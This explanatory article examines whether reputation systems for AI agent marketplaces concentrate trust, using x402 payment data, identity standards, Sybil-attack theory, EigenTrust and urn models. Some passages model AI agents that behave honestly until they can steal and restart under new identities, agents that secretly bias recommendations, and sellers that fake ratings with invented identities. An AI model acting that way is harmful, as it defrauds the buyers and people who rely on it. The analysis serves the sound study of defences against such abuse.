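# Do reputation systems for AI agent services inevitably concentrate trust?

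## What reputation systems do for AI agent services, and what concentration of trust means

A reputation system turns reports of past conduct into a signal, such as a star rating on a shopping site, that helps others choose whom to deal with. Since 2025 developers have been building such systems for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and increasingly pay other programs for help. An agent service is a task or resource that an AI agent sells or supplies to another agent or to a person. The question is whether systems that rate these services inevitably lead most of the market to rely on a few parties.

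Suppose a furniture company's purchasing agent has until noon to decide whether a timber supplier in Vietnam ships as much as it claims. The agent needs shipping records that the company does not have. A public directory lists eleven agents that sell such records at two cents a query, each claiming to offer complete and current data. The purchasing agent cannot check the records against the truth, because it would not need to buy them if it already knew the truth. It also cannot tell whether the eleven sellers are separate businesses or one business under eleven names. A seller might reveal the company's interest in the supplier, and its software might change after it has answered well. Bad records would waste only two cents on the query, but they could lead to an expensive mistake in the timber order.

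Software already makes purchases of about this size in large numbers. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66.1 million payments that buyers made through x402, a payment protocol for software, between March and August 2026. Some 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. Anyone can list a service in such a market, with any description. The buyers also had little experience of their own to go on. Of the 136,646 buyers active in one 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and about half of all buyer–provider pairs had a single payment between them. (A "buyer" here is a payment address, and one owner can hold several, so the true share of returning customers may be higher.)

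The sums are still tiny compared with the forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) cites analysts who expect agents to handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce by 2030, including ordinary shopping for people.

### Identity, reputation, certification and verification

The purchasing agent can look for four kinds of reassurance, and they are easy to run together.

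Identity links the program that replies to a party someone could hold to account. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish a protocol identity, which is a lasting name or key within a technical system, from an economic identity, which is the person or firm that would bear the consequences of fraud. An agent can easily have a protocol identity without an economic one, and its owner can then drop a disgraced name and register a new one. Even a solid identity does not guarantee that an agent is trustworthy. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, imagines a supplier that buys the agent its customers use to compare suppliers, keeps the name and software, and nudges the recommendations towards its own products. Sine has an interest in the problem because he is an executive at GoDaddy, which helped to write one of the identity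 standards described below, but his example is fair.

Reputation is the record of past conduct. Gatta and colleagues divide it into the level of the score and its maturity, meaning how much evidence lies behind it. In their model, an agent gets more work as either rises, and a good score attracts more work when a long record supports it, so a score of 95 after two jobs is worth much less than the same score after two thousand. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *AgentReputation*, give three reasons to doubt how well a record predicts the next job in software work: agents can tune themselves to the evaluation, skill at one task does not reliably carry over to another, and the checks behind a score range from a quick automated test to costly expert review.

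Reputation systems also face two recurring problems. In a cold start, a newcomer cannot build a record because nobody chooses a service without one. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence that one identity would not have. For example, if a directory ranks sellers by number of customers, a seller can open a thousand payment addresses and use them to pose as a thousand customers.

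In certification, a third party, the certifier, checks a provider and vouches for its identity or its quality. Ramji and colleagues point out that an identity credential attests to who a provider is but not to how good its work is. A hand-vetted list of providers does screen for quality, but its users depend on one authority's judgement and on how quickly its staff can approve newcomers.

Verification checks the delivered work itself, for instance by running the job a second time. It would be the best reassurance of the four if it were cheap, but for small purchases it usually isn't. Ramji and colleagues describe evaluation schemes with minimums of around a dollar, a hundred times the typical payment. That price pushes the buyer of a two-cent answer back towards ratings and lists, which is one reason it matters who controls them.

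Each of these methods needs a trust anchor, a party that a buyer accepts as trustworthy at the outset and from which it derives trust in others. Buyers need not share the same anchors. Ramji and colleagues propose scoring unfamiliar providers by starting from those a buyer has already paid, so two buyers can rate the same agent differently. This is called personalised trust. For the first purchases of a buyer with no history, they suggest a curated list. Even in a design without a central rater, then, a new buyer may begin by relying on someone else's choices.

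### The protocols in use

Five protocols come up often, and each has a use in the timber purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) "defines how LLMs communicate with external systems" (Anthropic, *What is Model Context Protocol?*). The purchasing agent would use it to reach its own company's order book. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents deal with each other. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate work (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). x402 handles payments by building a price request and a payment into an ordinary web exchange. Coinbase created it and has since handed it to a foundation with 40 members, whose launch the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July.

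Two proposed standards deal specifically with trust. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives agents public registries for identity, feedback and independent checks. Its contracts have been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment limits for agent markets. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's name to an internet domain, a certificate and a public log, so that a counterparty can confirm which agent it has reached. The ANS specifications are still drafts. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ANS establishes identity, and applications decide what a peer may do.

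Trust concentrates when many buyers rely on the word or record of the same party, called a trust hub. A shared protocol does not by itself concentrate trust. If every agent used A2A, they would have a common language, but this would not make them rely on A2A's maintainers to judge which data seller is honest.

### Three layers at which trust can concentrate

The most visible layer is the providers that get hired. If three data sellers receive nearly all the queries, trust has concentrated at that layer, however the rating system is designed.

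Trust can be more or less concentrated among the raters and scorers who judge providers than it is in the other layers, as ERC-8004 shows. The standard stores feedback publicly but leaves others to calculate scores from it, and De Rossi and colleagues expected "an ecosystem of specialized services for agent scoring" to develop. It is equally possible that nearly everyone will read the feedback through one popular scoring service, which would make the rater layer very concentrated even though the registry is open. The standard also allows the party that checks an agent's work to be a committee, a service with money at stake or a single trusted agent.

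Registries, certifiers and root lists make up the lowest layer. An agent registry lists agents with an identity, a description and sometimes ratings. A certificate authority is a certifier that vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website or organisation. Browsers and operating systems each keep a root programme, which is a list of the certificate authorities they accept, with rules for staying on it. Few buyers look at this layer, and agents are set to inherit it from the web. Scott Courtney, an engineering executive at GoDaddy, says in a Linux Foundation announcement that agent identity will rest on the domain names and public certificate authorities of the human web, which work "because no single operator owns" them. Even if this is true, the layer could still be concentrated, since two operators with half each would fit his description.

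### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few parties hold most of the transactions, ratings or certifications. The usual measures start from market shares. The simplest is the top-three share, which is the sum of the three largest parties' shares.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average gap in size between all pairs of parties, divided by twice the average size. It is 0 when all parties are equal and close to 1 when one party among many has everything.

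The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) squares each percentage share and adds up the squares, so that large parties weigh more than in proportion to their size:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. The US Department of Justice considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. These thresholds are meant for reviewing company mergers, and nobody has calibrated them for trust among software agents, so they serve here as a rough scale.

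If three data sellers handle 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the queries, their HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Twenty sellers with 5 per cent each have an HHI of 20 × 25 = 500, which indicates a dispersed market. But if buyers insist on a certificate and only two certifiers exist, each vouching for ten of the twenty sellers, the HHI among certifiers is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. If one certifier makes a serious mistake or shuts down, half the market loses its standing in a day, a risk that the sellers' HHI does not reflect.

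| Market | Top-three share | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent | 100% | 0.20 | 3,800 |
| The same three, plus 97 listed sellers with no sales | 100% | 0.98 | 3,800 |
| Twenty equal sellers | 15% | 0 | 500 |
| Two certifiers, each vouching for half of those twenty | 100% | 0 | 5,000 |

The Gini column is misleading. It gives the two certifiers a perfect score for equality because their shares are equal, and it rises from 0.20 to 0.98 when 97 idle listings join a market in which nobody's business has changed. When Albert Hirschman devised his own index in 1945, he objected that inequality measures ignore the number of parties, as Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) recounts. *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* (Vitalik Buterin, 2021) warns against carrying the measure over from incomes to other settings. Open registries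 are one such setting. A listing there costs little and may never attract a customer, so a high Gini may reflect little more than abandoned listings.

Measuring concentration also requires deciding what to count. Economists usually measure shares of revenue, as ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) notes, but in an agent market one could also count payments, customers, ratings or certificates, and the results can differ widely. Ramji and colleagues studied 813 x402 buyers that went on to try a new provider. Each buyer is about 0.1 per cent of the group, but one accounts for 31 per cent of the group's spending and 79 of them account for 91 per cent.

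### What "inevitable" could mean

Concentration is inevitable in the strictest sense if it is logically necessary that any system that lets anyone join and also withstands false identities has hubs. A single working counterexample would refute that claim. The claim is also easy to overstate, because a proof that every buyer needs some trust anchor would not show that all buyers need the same one.

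In a looser sense, "inevitably" means that market forces usually produce concentration. A provider with a good record gets more work, which lengthens its record. The model of Gatta and colleagues includes this loop, but it follows one agent at a time and rules out increasing returns to the score or the record taken alone, so it does not show how few winners a market will end up with. Testing a claim about what usually happens requires looking at many markets, because the outcome in one market can neither establish nor refute it.

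In its weakest sense, "inevitably" means that concentration is likely if people keep building reputation systems as they do now. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reason this way about agent markets in general in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They call the arrival of an agent economy inevitable but treat its rules as a matter of choice, and they predict that it will be vast and unplanned only "unless a change is made". Such a conditional forecast is compatible with the view that nothing about concentration is fixed.

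The strongest argument that reputation systems inevitably concentrate trust is that if anyone can create a thousand reviewers, somebody has to vouch for the ones that count. A more moderate position is that buyers don't have to rely on the same few hubs, but ratings and the economics of certification push them toward doing so. Others reply that the outcome depends on design, because buyers can compute scores from their own starting points, or ask for proofs and financial stakes instead of relying on reputation.

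## Why cheap identities push markets towards shared trust anchors

The simplest argument for inevitability starts with the fact that a new payment address or registry entry costs a software agent almost nothing, so one party can hold thousands of identities. Those identities can rate each other, and a seller that pays itself a cent for each review loses only the transaction fees. For ratings to mean anything, the system therefore has to give some identities more weight than others before the ratings come in. The last step is that trust gathers around the favoured identities and the market ends up with hubs. Good theory supports the earlier steps, but it isn't enough to establish this one.

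### Telling one party from many

The furniture company's purchasing agent could buy the same shipping record from three of the eleven sellers and compare the answers. This would expose a seller of bad data, but only if the three are separate businesses. File-sharing networks had the same problem in the early 2000s, because they kept copies of a file on several machines in case one was faulty or hostile. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether a participant in such a network can ever be sure that two participants it doesn't know are separate.

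His model favours the defenders by assuming that every message gets through, encryption works and nobody can jam the network. Even so, a participant has only three sources of information about a stranger: a trusted agency, its own tests, and reports from identities it has already accepted.

A test has to require something that one party could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur shows that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ different participants. If the test is easy enough for a seller with one ordinary server to pass, a seller with a thousand such servers can pass as a thousand sellers. The tests must also run simultaneously, because otherwise the same server can pass them one after another and collect unlimited identities.

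Requiring q accepted identities to vouch for each newcomer doesn't help much, because an attacker who controls q accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. If the honest participants don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q testers. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, that makes 100 false identities. Douceur concludes that in the PGP web of trust, where users of an encryption program vouch for each other's keys, false identities at the start undermine the whole chain of vouchers.

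John Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" concludes that without a "logically centralized authority" Sybil attacks are always possible, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and test every identity at the same moment. It considers those conditions unrealistic in a large system. It also notes that some systems depend on an authority implicitly. The storage network CFS, for example, identified machines partly by their IP addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which oversees how those addresses are allocated. An agent registry that asks each seller for a domain name would similarly rely on the organizations that manage domain names.

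A central authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if it can ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reads Douceur's result as proof that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but objects that he offers no way to meet this requirement. In practice, somebody has to check identities by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive in a market where anyone can list a service in seconds.

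Douceur's result concerns keeping false identities out entirely, but a reputation system can tolerate a thousand false reviewers as long as buyers give their reviews no weight.

### What honest newcomers pay

Cheap identities cause trouble even when each seller uses only one at a time, because a seller with a bad record can drop its name and come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this harms everyone else. In their model, players from a large population are paired at random each round. If both partners cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history attached to a name.

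When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round, but if new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by taking one. The remedy is to make a new name worth less than an old one. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they are established themselves. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". In their examples from early online trading, new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and newcomers who swapped playing cards by post had to send their card first.

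Dues work, but they are wasteful, since most newcomers have done nothing wrong. With permanent names the average player earns 1 per round. With free names the best achievable average is

1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 per cent of what the players could have earned. If a quarter leave, it is about 14 per cent. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better.

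The model favours older identities, but nobody in it runs a registry or issues certificates, so it is possible to favour some identities without creating a hub. However, the model assumes an accurate public history and random matching, which prevents participants from building a good record by dealing with themselves. In an open agent market, a seller can choose accounts it controls as its customers and use them to fake the record of an established identity.

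The paper also considers two ways to spare newcomers. The first is an entry fee, which would discourage name changes, but a fee large enough to deter rich players would keep poor ones out. The second is an intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic technique that prevents it from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. This restores full cooperation, but everyone has to trust the intermediary never to issue anyone a second pseudonym in the same community. The intermediary is therefore a trust anchor, but its task is narrow because it doesn't judge who is honest or competent. Another community could also use a different intermediary.

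### Why treating everyone alike fails

The third step of the argument, that some identities must count for more, rests on a theorem in Cheng and Friedman (2005), *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. The theorem is about symmetric rating systems, in which scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom. If agents swapped names but kept their ratings, each would keep its score. Ranking sellers by their number of good reviews is one example. Symmetry seems the fairest way to run a rating system because nobody starts with an advantage.

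Suppose a mediocre seller wants to exploit a symmetric reputation system in a market where another agent, Alba, has the top score. The seller invents a double for every other agent, then has the doubles rate each other and the seller exactly as the real agents do. The rating graph now consists of two identical halves that meet at the seller. Swapping the halves leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric system has to give Alba's double the same score as Alba, and the seller now controls an identity tied for first place. The only symmetric systems that avoid this are useless ones, such as a system that gives every agent the same score whatever they do. A program can copy a whole market quickly, using the ratings from a registry with public feedback.

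Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric reputation systems resist Sybil attacks, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021). One family of these systems treats ratings as links with limited capacity and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from a chosen starting point. If trust can reach a seller's false identities only through the seller, none of them can receive more than the seller does, however many there are.

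EigenTrust, a reputation algorithm for file-sharing networks, makes the role of the starting point easy to see. It adapts PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, and its scores solve the equation

t = (1 − a) Cᵀt + a p

Here t lists each agent's share of all trust, and C records how each agent divides its ratings among the others. The raised T swaps the rows and columns of C so that the formula adds up the ratings each agent receives. The list p sets where trust starts, and a is the restart weight. An agent's score is the share of time a buyer would spend with it while following recommendations through the market. At each step the buyer usually moves to an agent that the current one recommends, but with probability a returns to a starting point drawn from p.

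Suppose a market has two honest agents, A and B, who rate only each other, and eight invented agents who rate only each other in a ring. If the buyer restarts at any of the ten with equal probability, eight restarts in ten land in the ring. Because no ratings connect the two groups, the ring ends up with 80 per cent of all trust. With 98 invented agents, it would have 98 per cent.

If every restart now goes to A, the scores satisfy t_A = 0.8 t_B + 0.2 and t_B = 0.8 t_A, which gives A about 56 per cent and B about 44 per cent. The ring gets nothing because no restart or honest recommendation leads to it.

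| Ratings and restart | A | B | Invented agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart anywhere, with equal probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Restart from A | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Restart from B | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Restart from A, after B gives a tenth of its rating to the ring | 47% | 38% | 15% |

Stannat and colleagues do not regard the standard version of EigenTrust as fully distributed, because it restarts from a list of agents that its operators trust in advance. Whoever writes that list has considerable power.

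### When a trusted agent vouches for its own inventions

The zeros in the table depend on honest agents never rating a false one, which is optimistic. In the last row, B gives a tenth of its rating to a member of the ring, perhaps after one satisfactory two-cent purchase. The ring ends up with 15 per cent of all trust, because trust that enters it circulates there until the next restart. This share would be the same with eight thousand invented agents as with eight, so the damage has a limit, but it is much larger than B's rating would suggest.

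Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, thought the problem was worse than this. They studied networks in which members do jobs for each other without payment and use scores to decide whom to help. Each member computes its own scores from its own dealings and others' reports. An attacker does some honest work for a member to win its trust, then reports that invented agents have worked for the attacker. The member helps the invented agents in return. When one has used up its credit, the attacker creates another.

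Their theorem states that such an attack exists in any system with four properties. Agents without any dealings don't affect the scores, a single report can raise a stranger's score, and nobody gains by misreporting its own dealings. The fourth property is a weaker form of symmetry than Cheng and Friedman's. It allows each observer to start from itself, as long as the other agents' names don't affect the scores, so starting from oneself is not a complete defence.

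Ten years later, Stannat and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found a mistake in the 2011 proof. It ignored the work an attacker must do to win trust in the first place. Once that work is counted, the original theorem no longer holds, and Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. The impossibility result does hold under the further assumption that adding more false identities never lowers the scores of the earlier ones, which is true of several existing systems.

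The correction also suggests rationing referrals as a defence. If all the agents that one member vouches for must share the score that a single agent could have received, inventing more of them brings no more trust. Under a few further conditions, Stannat and colleagues prove that an attacker's total reputation stays within a fixed multiple of what its honest work earned. Extending this guarantee to the work an attacker can extract also requires assuming that the scores track work closely enough. Rationing also disadvantages honest agents, because a member who recommends twenty good newcomers has to split the same allowance among them.

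Seuken and Parkes (2014) had already reached a similar compromise in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*. If a trusted member can vouch for any number of strangers, an attacker can gain without limit from a fixed amount of work. If the member's credit falls as those strangers receive help, the gain is limited, though the attacker still receives some help it hasn't earned. Providers in agent markets get paid, unlike those in these networks, so the theorems do not apply exactly. But a seller of shipping records could earn a good reputation with honest answers and then use it to recommend fake sellers it had created. Limiting the effect of each recommendation would contain the damage without requiring all buyers to rely on the same recommender.

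### When it pays to cash in a good name

An agent can also abuse its reputation directly, by behaving well until customers trust it with something valuable, taking what it can, and starting again under a new name. Gatta and colleagues model reputation as capital that brings in business, and examine when an agent would rather keep that capital or exploit it by cheating. They define temptation as the value of cheating now minus the value of carrying on honestly. When temptation is zero or negative, the agent does at least as well by staying honest.

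The condition is easiest to read in the limiting case where reputation changes so slowly that a new identity stays small. Suppose there are no deposits and the agent behaves honestly after its restart. Then honesty pays when

f v / (1 − β) ≥ θ v − κ + β f v₀ / (1 − β)

Here v is the business that the agent's reputation brings in each period, up to a maximum of 1, and v₀ is the business of a new identity. The agent keeps a share f as its fee, could steal a share θ, and pays κ to start again. The factor β is the weight it gives to next period's income relative to this period's. The left side is the value of staying honest forever, and the right side is the value of one theft, minus the cost of a new start, plus the modest income that follows.

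Gatta and colleagues assume a fee of 6 per cent, a stealable share of 70 per cent, a reset cost of 0.05 and a new identity that starts with 1 per cent of the maximum business. With β at 0.9, honesty is more profitable until the agent handles about 45 per cent of the maximum, and theft is more profitable above that. With β at 0.95, the agent values the future enough to stay honest at every size. If β is 0.9 and the reset cost falls to zero, theft is more profitable at every size. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real market, but they show how much the incentive to stay honest can depend on the cost of starting again under a new identity.

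In this limiting case, and without a deposit, a seller's temptation to steal grows with its reputation whenever θ exceeds f/(1 − β). A better reputation brings in more future income, which the seller risks losing if it steals, but it also gives the seller access to more of other people's money. In the example with β at 0.9, θ is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, so temptation grows with reputation. A market that sends most of its business to a few highly rated agents could therefore be making theft more attractive to those agents.

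Requiring a deposit, or stake, which the agent loses if it cheats, makes cheating less profitable. In the same example, suppose the agent has to deposit 10 per cent of the value it handles, and locking up the money costs it 3 per cent of the deposit each period. Honesty is then more profitable than cheating at every size. But the deposit also reduces honest agents' profits, so they put less effort into quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

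The model supports the claim that easily replaced identities weaken reputation, but gives less support to the claim that this pushes markets towards shared trust anchors. An authority that knows who is behind each agent can discourage fresh starts under new identities, but so can a deposit or a long wait for new customers. Deposits require someone to decide when an agent has cheated, and buyers would have to trust that judge. The model does not show whether one judge would serve the whole market or each pair of traders would choose its own.

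### Does everyone need the same anchor?

Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out systems that treat all agents alike. A market can instead give a special position to one registry that everyone relies on, or it can let each buyer use itself as the anchor and work outwards from the agents it has dealt with. In the table, restarting from A and restarting from B produce different rankings, and both exclude the ring. With this kind of personalised trust, a thousand buyers have a thousand anchors. Some identities must therefore count for more than others, but it doesn't follow that the same ones must count for more with every buyer.

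Douceur's authority seems harder to replace with several, because its job is to ensure that nobody has two identities. But each market would need only one authority, and different markets could use different ones. Even within a single market, several certifiers may be workable. If five of them each issue one identity per party and never compare lists, a determined seller can get five identities, which is a much smaller problem than a thousand.

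People who think concentration is inevitable can reply that this works only for buyers with a purchase history. The purchasing agent has never bought shipping records, so when it starts from itself it reaches nobody. Most buyers in the x402 payment data also had little history. If most buyers are more or less newcomers, they need to borrow someone else's starting point, and the obvious choice is the one everybody else uses.

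Part of this reply follows logically. A buyer with no contacts can either choose at random, as members without trusted partners do in the model of Seuken and Parkes, or rely on another party's judgement. Random choice is a poor option where identities are free. In the market with two honest agents and eight invented ones, it picks an invented agent four times in five, and the furniture company stands to lose far more than two cents. So a newcomer that wants to use ratings safely has to begin with an anchor outside its own experience.

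Using the same anchor for everyone is convenient but not necessary. The furniture company is new to shipping records, but it has a bank, a freight company and customers of its own, and its agent could start from the providers they use. Seuken and Parkes note that such existing relationships can protect against false identities. They cite credit networks, in which vouching for someone means agreeing to cover their debts, so a member who vouches for false identities it created must cover their debts itself.

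Convenience may still be enough to concentrate the market. Buyers have to work to collect ratings from a bank and a freight company, but not to use the default list that comes with their purchasing software. Sellers also prefer a single list, because qualifying for one that every buyer consults is easier than qualifying for fifty.

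## Why ratings and certification can produce a few winners

Suppose all eleven sellers of shipping records are honest, separate businesses with equally good data. One of them could still end up with nearly all the queries, because each sale helps attract the next buyer. This second argument for inevitability requires only that buyers consider what earlier buyers did, and the outcome depends on how much weight they give it.

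### How past sales attract the next buyer

Mathematicians describe this feedback with urn models, in which each seller is an urn and each sale adds a ball to one of them. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher proposed one in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* as a model of competing products. The next buyer picks seller i with probability

P(i) = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ)

Here nᵢ is the number of sales seller i has made. The exponent a, which is unrelated to EigenTrust's restart weight, measures how strongly buyers follow each other. If a is 0, they ignore past sales. A buyer that buys from the same seller as one random past customer behaves as if a were 1. A buyer that keeps asking random pairs of past customers until both name the same seller, then buys there, behaves as if a were 2. A buyer that always chooses the seller with the most sales behaves as if a were very large.

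If two sellers have 60 and 40 past sales, the leader's chance of making the next sale is about 55 per cent when a is 0.5, 60 per cent when a is 1 and 69 per cent when a is 2. Since the leader starts with 60 per cent of past sales, its share will tend to fall when a is 0.5 and rise when a is 2. The table shows the two sellers' average path, ignoring luck.

| Exponent a | Leader's chance of the next sale | Leader's share after 1,000 sales | After 10,000 sales | In the long run |
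|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | Settles at a level that depends on luck |
| 2 | 69% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

The same three outcomes hold for any number of sellers. Below 1, shares even out. Above 1, one seller eventually makes every sale. At exactly 1, shares settle at random levels. *From Polya urns to the OK Corral* (2010) gives the distribution of the final shares for two sellers. If they start with one sale each, the first seller's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, even though the sellers are identical. If they start with 60 and 40 sales, the leader's final share is usually between 50 and 70 per cent.

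A seller can lead permanently without having a large share. According to *The dominating colour of an infinite Pólya urn model* (2015), one seller eventually takes a permanent lead whenever a is above 0.5. But when a is between 0.5 and 1, that seller's share shrinks towards everyone else's.

Even when a is above 1, a monopoly can take a long time to form. For two sellers, *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) finds that the chance of still having no clear leader after n sales falls in proportion to n¹⁻ᵃ. If a is 1.1, a thousand times as many sales only halves that chance. Once a leader has emerged in a large market, it is hard to dislodge. A seller with 52 per cent of a long sales history will almost never drop to 51.

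Early sales therefore matter a lot. If a is 2 and the leader is ahead by three sales to two, its rival overtakes it and wins the market about one time in five. If the leader has the same share but is ahead by 60 sales to 40, the rival wins less than one time in a thousand.

The urn model supports inevitability only if buyers keep behaving as if a were above 1, and careful buyers have little reason to. If a seller gets 95 per cent of jobs right, a hundred independent ratings are enough to estimate its success rate to within about four percentage points. Ten thousand ratings narrow that to about half a point. The seller with more ratings is only a slightly safer choice, so a buyer that weighs the evidence should care less about volume as records grow. Software that sorts sellers only by number of sales does not make this adjustment. Real markets also tend to be less extreme than the model.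 *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that they often have several very large players instead of one monopolist.

### Buyers who experiment, and newcomers

Buyers could experiment by making some purchases from a seller picked at random, whatever its record. If a is 1, any steady amount of experimenting eventually evens out the sellers' shares. If a is 2, the leader of a two-seller market still keeps about 95 per cent of the business when one purchase in ten is random, and the shares even out only when at least half of purchases are random. Buyers would also have to screen out fake sellers before experimenting.

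Sorkin's *The Power of Choice in a Generalized Polya Urn Model* studies a more deliberate kind of experimenting, in which each buyer draws up a shortlist that favours sellers with more sales, then picks the one on it with the fewest. If a is above 1, this rule makes equal shares possible but does not guarantee them, because some sellers may still stop selling.

Letting new sellers in doesn't prevent a monopoly either. In *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem*, Chung, Handjani and Jungreis let a new seller enter with a fixed probability at each sale. If a is above 1, nearly every sale eventually goes to one dominant seller or to a newcomer making its first sale. If one sale in ten went to a newcomer, the dominant seller would end up with about 90 per cent of the market, and most of the others would hardly sell again. An open registry could keep gaining new sellers and still be this concentrated.

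### Superstars with and without superior talent

The urn model assumes that all sellers are equally good. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explained how a seller could win most of a market by being only slightly better than its rivals. Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005) summarises the theory as a combination of differences in talent and cheap copying. A singer on stage can fill only one hall, which leaves audiences elsewhere for lesser singers. Once recordings are cheap, every listener can hear the best singer, and the others lose their audiences even if they are nearly as good.

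A star can attract a large audience without getting rich. Adler retells an example by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, in which two listeners each value artist A's work at $1 and artist B's at $2. Without recordings, each artist sells to one listener at those prices. With free copying, B could serve both listeners, but if B charges $1.50, A can charge 25 cents and win both. B can therefore charge no more than $1 each and earns the same $2 as before. Low earnings would not stop a seller of shipping records from being a trust hub, because that depends on how many buyers rely on its data.

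A seller that is far better than its rivals may earn more by charging a high price to a few customers than by serving the whole market. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also argues that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings, and that superstars can appear even in markets where products can't be copied cheaply.

Adler's own theory, from a 1985 paper also called *Stardom and talent*, does not require any difference in talent. People enjoy an artist more when they know more about the work, and they learn partly by talking to other fans and reading the news. They therefore enjoy a popular artist more than an equally good unknown. If listeners first choose at random, one artist gets slightly more of them by luck, others switch to that artist, and the lead grows. An equally talented rival cannot win them back with a slightly lower price,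 because the discount doesn't give them other fans to talk to. Listeners may also conclude that the rival is worse when they are only less familiar with the work.

Adler's theory doesn't carry over directly to purchasing agents, because they don't need to discuss shipping records with others. They do benefit from a popular seller's longer record, and perhaps from software that other customers have already written to connect to that seller. But these advantages are limited, because each addition to the record provides less new information and an AI agent can often write the connecting software itself. Adler also describes a 1988 model by Glenn MacDonald in which audiences favour performers who have performed well before, but equally talented performers still do equally well. A rating system that reports how often a seller succeeds, without rewarding the seller for volume, is closer to MacDonald's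 model than to Adler's.

Cheap testing would weaken Adler's argument further. If the purchasing agent could check a sample of each seller's records for a fraction of a cent, an unknown seller could show its quality immediately, and an early lead would matter little. Rosen's argument would still hold and might become stronger, because every buyer could identify the best seller and switch to it.

### Sellers that are never fully booked

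The best human translator can work only so many hours a week. Once those hours are booked, customers hire the second-best translator, who then gets ratings the best one would otherwise have received. A provider can run a copy of an AI agent for every customer, so this overflow can disappear. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) compares this difference to the one between software, which a few companies often dominate, and cars or furniture, which are expensive to copy.

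In each round of AI-Work, a simulated job market, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform allocates jobs by price and by reputation for the type of task. The quality of an agent's work then changes that reputation. When the researchers raised the number of jobs an agent could hold at once from one to eight, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose sharply in markets with few types of task, because the same highly rated agents could take more of the work. It rose much less in markets with many types. Where agents could hold several jobs, going from one type of task to 64 cut the Gini coefficient from 0.70 to 0.24.

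The agents in these runs acted at random, so the results come from the market's rules rather than the behaviour of AI models. In another experiment, eight language models competed with two fixed strategies, and the two most successful models each won about 15 per cent of the market. The rules helped to keep these shares low, because each agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round and so could not have won more than about 19 per cent.

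The effect of task variety suggests that business can spread widely when buyers' needs differ. Chishti and Oyinloye propose separate reputation cards for different kinds of work, so that a good record in debugging doesn't count as a good record in security auditing. But a market can have a low Gini coefficient overall even when every niche is a monopoly. If 64 agents each control one type of task, business is evenly spread, but a buyer of shipping records has only one seller.

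Some limits on capacity remain. A seller that looks up answers in a database can serve another customer almost for free, but one whose agent audits software by running a large model for an hour has to pay for computing power every time. Suppliers of models and data also limit how many requests a seller can make in a given period. When a leading seller reaches one of these limits, its customers have to wait, pay more or go to rivals, and those who switch give the rivals a chance to build a track record. That chance may not last if the leader can rent more computing power.

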